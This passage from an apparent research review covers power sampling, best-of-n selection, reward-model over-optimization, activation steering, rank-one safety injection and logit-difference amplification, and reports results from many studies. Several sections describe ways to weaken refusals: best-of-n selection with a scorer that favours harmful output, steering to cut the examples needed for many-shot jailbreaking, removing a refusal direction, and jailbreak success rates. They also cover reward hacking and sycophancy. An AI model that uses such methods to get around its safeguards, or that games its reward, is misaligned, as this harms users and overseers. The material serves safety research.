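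Later work improved the sampler by changing where rewrites begin. Most tokens in a solution follow from earlier decisions, so a rewrite from a random position seldom changes the approach. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper), rewrite from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. On MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 67.4% with random positions to 71.9%. They also compared this version of power sampling with best-of-n selection, which generated responses until it had used at least as many tokens, then chose the one with the highest average log-probability. Power sampling scored higher than best-of-n with low-temperature samples in five of six comparisons.

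However, a better sampler can raise scores even if the power distribution is not the right target. In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. At high α, nearly all the rewrites that Karan and Du's procedure accepted raised the response's probability, so it behaved like a search for likely responses. Another sampler develops 64 candidates in parallel, but its final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them.

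Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models to match the power distribution directly. Training maximizes the average of α × ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) over responses sampled from *q*, where *p* is the starting model and *q* is the model being trained. This is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from *q* to the power distribution, since the normalizing constant Z(x) does not depend on *q*. If the power distribution were responsible for the gains, the trained models should have done better than approximate samplers.

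| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Parallel sampler | Best-of-n | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 38.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 29.2% |

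The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the best results on both tests, but the trained Phi-3.5-mini gained little or nothing over simpler methods. The largest gain over temperature 1 on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was about ten of 198 questions. Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the power distribution helps only when the starting model already suits the task, and that most of the benefit of power sampling comes from selecting likely responses. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak because it comes from only two models. The second has better support, since best-of-n roughly matched the parallel sampler in three of the four comparisons.

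The third model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, has no score because training made its responses far too short. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any particular long response is extremely unlikely, even if the model usually writes long ones. For instance, a 20-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% is about 50 million times as likely as a 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 90%. Raising both responses' probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to more than 10^30. Sharpening therefore produced the likeliest-string problem in a real model, favoring short responses over the long ones that the model normally gave.

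Counting final answers instead of exact wordings avoids part of this problem, and training on majority votes uses the same idea. Ji and colleagues drew sixteen solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each MATH500 problem and took the most common answer. This scored 78.9%, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler, although the sampler did better on most other combinations of model and test.

Sharpening can also make a model worse. Ji and colleagues found that low temperature reduced the MATH500 score of a DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning from 49.2% to 41.2%. They warn that power sampling could strengthen hazardous behavior as effectively as mathematical reasoning, because it relies entirely on the starting model's probabilities. None of these power-sampling experiments measured refusals, so the warning remains untested.

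## Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, software draws *n* responses to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring response. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks a numerical answer, or a reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned on human comparisons of responses to output a score. Selection therefore usually adds information from outside the model, whereas lowering the temperature uses only the model's own probabilities. The effect of selection depends on which responses the scorer rates highest and how often the model produces them.

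### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of response with probability *p*, and the scorer always rates that kind above all others. Best-of-n then returns that kind whenever at least one of the *n* samples is of that kind, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability in one draw | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.0% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
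| 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 22.6% |

Selection makes all four responses more common, whereas amplification would have made them rarer because they start below even odds. With 16 draws, the log-odds of the rarest response rise by 2.8, which is almost exactly ln 16, and those of the 30% response rise by 6.6. Selection therefore acts like a push of about ln n on rare responses and a larger push on common ones. A model that starts out safer gains more, as it would under amplification, but no model becomes less safe as long as the scorer correctly identifies safe responses.

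If the scorer rates harmful responses highest, best-of-n selection makes a model less safe. With 16 draws, a model that is safe 90% of the time returns a safe response only if every draw is safe, which happens 0.9^16 = 18.5% of the time. This turns a mostly safe model into a mostly harmful one, whereas amplification never moves a disposition's probability from one side of 50% to the other. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* cites two studies from 2024 that used best-of-n this way to get around models' refusals.

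Best-of-n makes a model do more of whatever the scorer rates highest, within the limits of what the model can produce. It amplifies the model's own disposition only when the scorer favors the responses the model already tends to give.

### How far selection can move a model

Let *u* be a response's percentile, the probability that a single draw scores no higher than it does. The best of *n* draws has a percentile of at most *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n is n × u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of a response at percentile *u* by that factor, which is at most *n*.

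Best-of-*n* selection can suppress a common response far more strongly than it can promote a rare one. It can make a response at most *n* times as likely, and this limit is reached only at the top of the ranking. With 16 draws, a response in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the bound on the KL divergence from the starting model:

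KL ≤ ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The bound on the divergence is 1.84 nats for 16 draws and 5.91 nats for 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the true divergence is below the bound by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For long texts, δ is usually very small, so the bound is nearly exact. But if a model has only two possible responses, each with probability 50%, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats for any *n*.

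The same paper shows that a selected response can outscore a fresh draw from the starting model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 draws, because the fresh draw has a one in *n* + 1 chance of having the highest score.

A small divergence from the starting model is a poor guide to safety, although developers often take it as a sign that a method has preserved the model's abilities. The scorer that turned a 90% safe model into an 18.5% safe one caused a divergence of only 1.4 nats.

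### What the starting model has to cover

Selection can make a response at most *n* times as likely, so its success depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to the desired responses. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a good response on half of its prompts and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the other half. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 succeeds on about half of the prompts. Drawing a hundred times as many responses raises the overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

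Chen and colleagues, who proved that best-of-n depends on coverage, also asked how pretraining produces it. Developers usually judge pretraining by how well the model predicts text, and a low KL divergence between the data and the model guarantees some coverage. But the guarantee is weak, because the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the divergence, which tends to grow with response length.

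In the paper's experiments, which used small models trained on a graph-reasoning task with three sequence lengths, coverage was better than the guarantee implied. The final divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not depend on length. As training continued, the divergence kept falling but coverage sometimes got worse, so the model that predicts text best is not always the best starting point for selection.

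### Imperfect scorers

Most scorers make mistakes, and drawing more responses raises the chance that at least one is bad but scored highly. If one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score, a single draw returns such a response 0.1% of the time and best-of-512 returns one 40% of the time. The scorer may be accurate on nearly all responses and still be wrong about the one it picks. This problem is called over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

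Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage. Let true quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the starting model's ordinary responses. Let *C* measure how poorly the model covers the desired responses. If the target is simply a kind of response that the model gives with probability *p*, then *C* is 1/p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most:

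C/n + ε√n

As *n* increases, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to be among the draws, and the second grows because the draws include more responses that the scorer misjudges. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at *n* = 100. At *n* = 10,000 the first is 0.001 but the second is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The researchers also construct cases where the loss itself grows with √n. Any method that only samples and scores responses has a worst-case loss of at least a quarter of ε√C.

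Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They drew up to 512 responses to each question from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks from many fields), and selected among the responses with an open reward model called OASST. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual responses from the reward model's score. To compute the penalty, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary GSM8K answers, and used its prediction error on each new response to measure how unusual that response was.

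| Test | Reward model, best result at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy was nine-tenths lower when the reward model selected from 512 responses than when it selected from fewer. The penalty largely prevented the drop on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so choosing the most familiar-looking response beat choosing the one with the highest score. Some of this gain may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyze, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, detailed solution that reached the wrong answer and ignored the required format.

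A better scorer can avoid the decline, at least for realistic values of *n*. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per GSM8K question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Selecting with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while selecting with ArmoRM, a larger reward model, raised it by 13.1%. They also designed an alternative to best-of-n that limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. With OASST, this method raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to a single draw, which is within the margin of error.

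Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, as *n* grows, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. To test this, they used one reward model as the standard of true quality and trained much smaller reward models to imitate its judgments. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. Across the experiments, true quality sometimes rose and then collapsed, and sometimes any selection made the responses worse. Their method for finding the best *n* requires true quality scores for a calibration sample, and a developer may not have those scores.

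### Scoring responses by the model's own likelihood

The scorer can also be the starting model itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without new information from outside. Its explanation is that a model can judge responses better than it can generate them. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response can be intractable. On this account, self-improvement is sharpening, which moves probability toward responses that the model already rates highly but seldom produces.

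In the theory, the score is the log-probability of the whole response, and a model is sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely response with probability close to 1. One way to sharpen a model is to draw *N* responses to each training prompt, keep the most likely one, and fine-tune the model on those responses. Another is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leads to the power distribution.

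Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on best-of-N picks works under two assumptions. The first is that the model being trained can represent the distribution of those picks. The second is coverage, which means that the starting model gives its likeliest response enough probability. The number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where *p* is that probability, and any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities must have some dependence of this kind. Their basic result for reinforcement learning also requires the likeliest response to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed factor. With deliberate exploration and a suitably structured class of models, reinforcement learning can succeed even where coverage is poor.

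These theorems concern only whether training reaches the most likely response, and whether that response is good is an empirical question. The coverage assumption is also very hard to meet for long texts. If the most likely response has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, 1/p is about 50 trillion. The researchers therefore also prove versions of their results for the weaker goal of reaching a response that is almost as likely as the most likely one.

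The researchers drew up to 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and kept the most likely one. They tested seven general-purpose models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and a specialized model on an arithmetic game. Selection beat a single draw at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. It also beat temperature 0, a stronger baseline that takes far less compute, on at least one task per model, but not in every case. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 draws, which are far too few to find the single most likely long response, so selection probably helped because correct responses tend to be more likely than incorrect ones. The researchers observed this tendency in every combination they examined.

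Drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. One cause was a weak starting model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was a bias toward short responses, which are more probable but leave out the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally improved accuracy more than selecting by total log-probability.

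Fine-tuning on the selected responses retained some of the benefit when the model generated only one response. Compared with the starting model at temperature 0, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-mini and 9% for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral-7B figure has a wide margin of error. Phi-3.5-mini also gained 12% on a logic test but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations where selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

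Best-of-n selection may not amplify a disposition even when the scorer uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose again that a model has one way to refuse, with probability 30%, and seven ways to comply, each with probability 10%. The refusal is the most likely single response, so best-of-16 by likelihood returns it whenever it appears among the 16 samples, which happens 99.7% of the time. The selection sharpens the distribution over responses but reverses the model's disposition to comply, which it does 70% of the time without selection.

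Choosing the most common kind of response amplifies the model's disposition. Returning a response from the majority of 15 samples lowers a 30% refusal rate to 5% and raises a 60% rate to 79%. Both changes slightly more than triple the log-odds of refusal. The scorer must therefore favor the kinds of response the model gives most often, and matching the model's probabilities for exact wordings is not enough.

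### Preferences that reward models inherit

Reward models fall between an independent check and the model's own likelihood, because developers build them from language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the original model's leanings the reward models keep. They had ten leading open reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for something positive, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something negative. To compare values, they used word lists that psychologists had validated. One list covers agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") and another communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends").

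On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized. The ten top-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

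Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, in both the base and post-trained versions. They also ranked every token in the shared vocabulary by how much more probable it was under one model than the other, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to use. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked closer to the Llama end than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly widened with model size.

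These reward models came from several developers, so differences in training data could have contributed. To rule this out, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same settings and human preference data. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the final gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. The same amount did not close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on either Llama or Gemma.

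A large gap also remained in an existing pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved its leanings.

Selecting among a Llama model's responses with a Llama-based reward model may therefore amplify some of the model's own values along with the qualities that human raters rewarded. This is an inference, because the experiments scored one-word answers and did not select among full responses. A reward model from another family would not share the Llama model's leanings, but it would push the selected responses toward its own.

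## Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it computes each token's probability, so it can affect every response the model might give. Best-of-n selection, by contrast, works on finished responses. In most experiments, steering behaves more like a push than like amplification. Researchers often describe it as strengthening something the model already has, which is right in the sense that it seems to work only on concepts the model already represents.

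### Making and applying a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token is represented by a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer uses the list to calculate an amount to add to each number, and the final list determines the scores for possible next tokens.

The most common way to make a steering vector, contrastive activation addition, compares activations from two sets of examples that differ in one behavior. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model. Their datasets consist of questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behavior. For each behavior, they took 250 questions, appended each answer in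 turn, and recorded the activations at the answer token in layer 13. They then averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other:

s = mean of a(x, y⁺) − mean of a(x, y⁻)

Here *x* is the question, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, y⁻ is the other answer, and *a* stands for the activations. Anything the two sets share, such as question topics, cancels out. The remainder, *s*, is the steering vector.

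To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of *s* to the activations at the chosen layer:

a′ = a + m × s

A positive strength *m* should make the behavior more likely and a negative one less likely. The weights stay the same, so the software can stop steering at any time. The best layer to steer depends on the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) scanned every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The best layer was between a third and just over half of the way through the network in three models, and about two-thirds in Qwen2.5-7B.

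### The belief account

Bigelow and colleagues offer a reason why adding a vector should give every input the same push. They assume that a model represents a concept, such as a certain personality, as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds of the concept rise linearly as the activations move in that direction. If the activations extend a distance *β* in that direction, the log-odds are *aβ* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Adding *m* units of the direction therefore raises the log-odds by *am*, whatever *β* was.

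The probability then follows an S-curve as the strength increases. If each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, a response that starts at 2% reaches 13% at strength 1, 53% at strength 2, 89% at strength 3 and 98% at strength 4.

The account treats the model's probability for a concept as a belief. Steering changes the prior belief, and examples in the prompt supply evidence. On the log-odds scale the two effects add up:

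log-odds = b + a × m + g × N^r

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept, *g* sets their weight, and *r* is less than 1, so each further example adds less. Steering can thus replace examples. If b = −4, a = g = 1 and r = 0.5, an unsteered model reaches even odds after 16 examples, and a model steered at strength 2 reaches them after 4. Modest steering could therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behavior.

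Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely adopts, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, so they did not need a judge. They fitted the formula's four constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict behavior at the others. The correlation between the predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98, and it was also 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

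These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because many S-shaped formulas with four adjustable constants would fit the data closely, and because the researchers fitted averages over questions, which can hide differences between inputs. The direction of the effect is better evidence about amplification. The personas were unlikely at the start, so amplification would have made them rarer, but positive steering made them more common. Traits that were likelier at the start, such as an interest in science, responded similarly, although the predictions were less accurate (a correlation of 0.87).

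The straight-line relationship broke down beyond a steering strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. At very high strengths, the probability of an answer that fit the persona drifted to 50%. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concepts in a way that a single direction cannot capture, that their method may have produced poor vectors, or that the model may not represent the concepts at all, in which case no strength would help.

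On this account, steering works only with concepts the model already represents. Within that limit, strong steering can still instill a new disposition.

### Why some behaviors are hard to steer

Steering can move some inputs the wrong way. Braun and colleagues measured the difference between the scores of two answers, which is the log-odds of one against the other, with and without steering. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. An equal push on every input would have raised it for all of them, so the idea of a uniform push describes averages better than individual inputs, at least for two-answer questions in this one model from 2023.

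Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of building the steering vector, some of which added instructions or worked examples to the prompts, and all seven worked about equally well. Yet the vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Steering was more reliable for behaviors where the individual pairs of answers gave similar directions, and where the activations for the two kinds of answers formed separate clusters. When the directions differ, their average may suit few inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of the study, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behavior.

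A signal-to-noise ratio combines the distance between the two clusters with their spread:

SNR = |s|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations within each group. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) calculated this ratio for six models and 38 datasets. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as the increase in the score difference per unit of strength. In simulated activations, where the concept's true direction was known, the ratio was high when the steering vector closely matched that direction. Poor steering may therefore often mean that the subtraction found the wrong direction, though the evidence from real models is only a correlation.

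Steering may also fail because the model represents the concept in an unsuitable form, or not at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to activations at earlier layers. If the correct next word already had the highest score there, the concept was in a form that the output step could use. Across 24 two-way distinctions and five models, the accuracy of this early readout predicted steerability with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points for a distinction between continents, but typically by less than one point for distinctions between odd and even numbers.

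Billa distinguishes three cases. If the early readout detects the concept, subtracting averages gives a working vector. If only a small trained network detects it, the model represents the concept but subtraction fails, though more complex methods might work. If neither detects it, Billa expects every steering method to fail. This prediction could be wrong, because the trained network might miss a concept that the model represents in some other way. The experiments covered only single-word answers, which are simpler than a disposition such as refusing.

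Steering toward a user's writing preferences is similarly uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked much better for some preferences than for others, and vectors made from examples of a style could lose some of their effect when the model wrote summaries and emails. Adding more vectors at once substantially weakened the traits.

### What steering costs

Raj measured how much steering damages abilities it isn't meant to change. The experiment covered seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models. For each behavior and direction, Raj chose the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit, then retested that setting on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behavior and kept losses within the limit.

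| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting, out of 56 | Settings that passed the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The behavioral effect usually persisted in the retest, and most failures at the strictest limit were on the ability tests. Some of these failures may be due to noise, because Raj applied the limit to the pessimistic end of a confidence interval.

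Even settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which was not one of the three tests. This estimate is rough because each setting was tested on only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop. Steering one behavior could also change others, which matters when developers combine safety methods.

The effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers, which a model judge scored from 0 to 4 for each behavior. Positive steering for sycophancy raised the average score from 2.29 to 2.77. With positive steering for refusal, the average fell slightly from 2.62 to 2.51 instead of rising as intended, though with 24 prompts per behavior, the drop may be chance. Both positive and negative steering for hallucination raised the hallucination score.

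### Rank-one safety injection

A developer can also build a steering vector into the weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their version rank-one safety injection and describe it as amplifying a model's alignment. Earlier research had found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations could disable its refusals, and they wanted to do the reverse. They took 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, computed the difference between the average activations, and scaled it to length 1 to get a safety direction ŝ. They then edited every weight matrix *W* that writes its output into the running activations:

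W′ = W + α × ŝ × w̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows. For an input *x*, the edit adds α × (w̄ · x) × ŝ to the matrix's output. The product w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in the original output. The edit therefore moves the activations in the safety direction by an amount that varies with the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

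The researchers tested nine models that already had safety training. The table shows the refusal rate on 550 harmful requests, the share of 512 harmless requests that the model answered, and the success rate of jailbreaks (adversarial prompts) from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4% → 99.8% | 99.4% → 99.0% | 42.3% → 8.2% |
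| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% → 100% | 98.8% → 99.8% | 3.5% → 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5% → 99.6% | 99.6% → 98.6% | 93.7% → 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9% → 100% | 100% → 99.4% | 81.2% → 43.9% |
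| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |

Most scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by about a point or less, but the smallest Qwen model lost 4.4 points on a reading test. The two smallest models also became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

All nine models initially had refusal rates above 50%, so either amplification or a push toward refusal would have raised those rates. On jailbreaks, the two should have opposite effects for the five models that initially complied with more than 80% of them, because amplification would make these models less safe. The jailbreak success rate fell by at least 32 points in all five, which is consistent with a push toward refusal. The model judge's errors would have to be very large to reverse drops of this size.

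### Recovering refusals and latent skills

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried the method on four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models refused too rarely to provide a useful safety direction, so when collecting the activations, the researchers added a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests. They removed this prompt before testing. For comparison, they also made a version of the edit without the system prompt.

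| Dolphin model | Refusal rate before | Direction found with system prompt | Direction found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

With the system prompt, the edit again pushed the models toward refusal rather than amplifying their existing dispositions. Amplification would have lowered the first model's refusal rate and left the second's unchanged, but their log-odds of refusal rose by 1.0 and 1.8. In some cases, the restored refusals were easy to get around. After the edit, the Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 8B refused every plain harmful request, but 82.3% of the jailbreaks in one collection still worked, down from 90.3%.

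The edit did not instill the disposition to refuse, since all four models already refused some harmful requests, but it may have instilled refusals of particular requests that a model had practically never refused. The comparison without the system prompt suggests that fine-tuning had left some models with more of this disposition than others. In the Llama 3.1 8B version, harmful requests alone still activated a usable direction. In the other three, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests no longer pointed toward refusal, and adding it made the models less safe.

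The researchers extracted a working refusal direction from the activations of even those three models, which shows that the models could represent refusal when an instruction called for it. Most plausibly, the fine-tuning weakened the link between harmful requests and refusal without removing the ability to refuse. The edit made refusal the default again. This is closer to recovering a disposition than to instilling one, although the direction may come from a general ability to follow an instruction to decline rather than from the original safety training. Repeating the experiment on a model that had never had safety training would help distinguish the two explanations.

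*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment that provides a clearer case of a latent skill. The experiment used no examples of the desired behavior. It trained 32 steering vectors on a single arithmetic prompt, each to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The base version of Qwen-1.8B had to multiply two small sums, such as 5 + 6 and 2 + 7. The prompt included one solved example that gave only the final answer, which led the model to answer immediately and get 11% of such problems right.

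Seven of the vectors made the model write out intermediate steps. One of these raised accuracy to 63% on problems with different numbers. A fixed vector trained on one problem could hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the individual steps. For this kind of prompt, steering brought out that skill by greatly strengthening the model's disposition to work through the problem. The example is dated, since post-training now routinely teaches models to reason in steps.

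### Logit-difference amplification

A direction can also come from the contrast between two versions of a model. Logit-difference amplification compares the two versions' next-token probabilities and extrapolates the difference. The interpretability company Goodfire presented the idea in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) as a way to find unwanted side effects of training that are too rare for standard tests to catch. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) similarly uses amplified differences to audit fine-tuned models.

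The same technique can estimate how often a model fails. Let *M* be a model before safety fine-tuning and *N* the model afterwards. For each possible next token *u*:

ln p_t(u) = ln p_M(u) + t × (ln p_M(u) − ln p_N(u)) − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting *t* to −1 gives the safer model *N*, and 0 gives *M*. Positive values continue past *M*, away from the safety training. Each unit of *t* adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between two given tokens in a given context, so this is another push, but its size depends on the context. It amplifies the difference between two models and can make a very rare response common.

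Suppose a failure depends on a choice between two tokens and has a probability of 0.1% in *N* and 1% in *M*. The difference in log-odds is 2.3. Setting *t* to 1 raises the failure rate to about 9%, and setting *t* to 2 raises it to 51%.

Measuring rare failures directly takes many samples, called rollouts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, illustrate the problem with a version of Qwen3-8B that developers might fine-tune to write safer code. The model should compare secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand rollouts usually contain no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.15%. Measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand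 rollouts.

Their alternative first scans different values of *t* without labeling any responses, using the KL divergence from *M* to estimate where failures become common but the failure rate has not yet leveled off. They then draw and label 1,024 responses at the chosen value *t\**. In the coding example, *t\** was 4.5 and 124 responses failed. Each failure also shows how quickly its own probability changes with *t*, which the researchers can calculate from the two models' token probabilities. The average over the failures gives the slope *S* of the logarithm of the failure rate, and a straight line leads back to the rate *P*(*t*) of either original model:

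ln P(t) = ln P(t\*) + (t − t\*) × S

This line is an approximation, because the failure rate combines many complete responses. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore compared 41 estimates with direct counts, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. Of the other four, one estimate for a complete function was five times too high and another was about eight times too low.

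Two related methods also save many samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, interpolate between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweighting each harmful response by how likely the original model is to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement.

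Reweighting works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the failures sampled under amplification included none of the original model's failing programs. Reweighting those samples gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. On tasks where the amplified samples covered nearly all of the original failures, reweighting was usually more accurate. An auditor would not know in advance which situation applied, because checking requires the direct count that these methods are supposed to replace. The 41 comparisons cover only short pieces of code from versions of one model, so they don't test how well the method would estimate rare failures in long conversations.

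## Pruning

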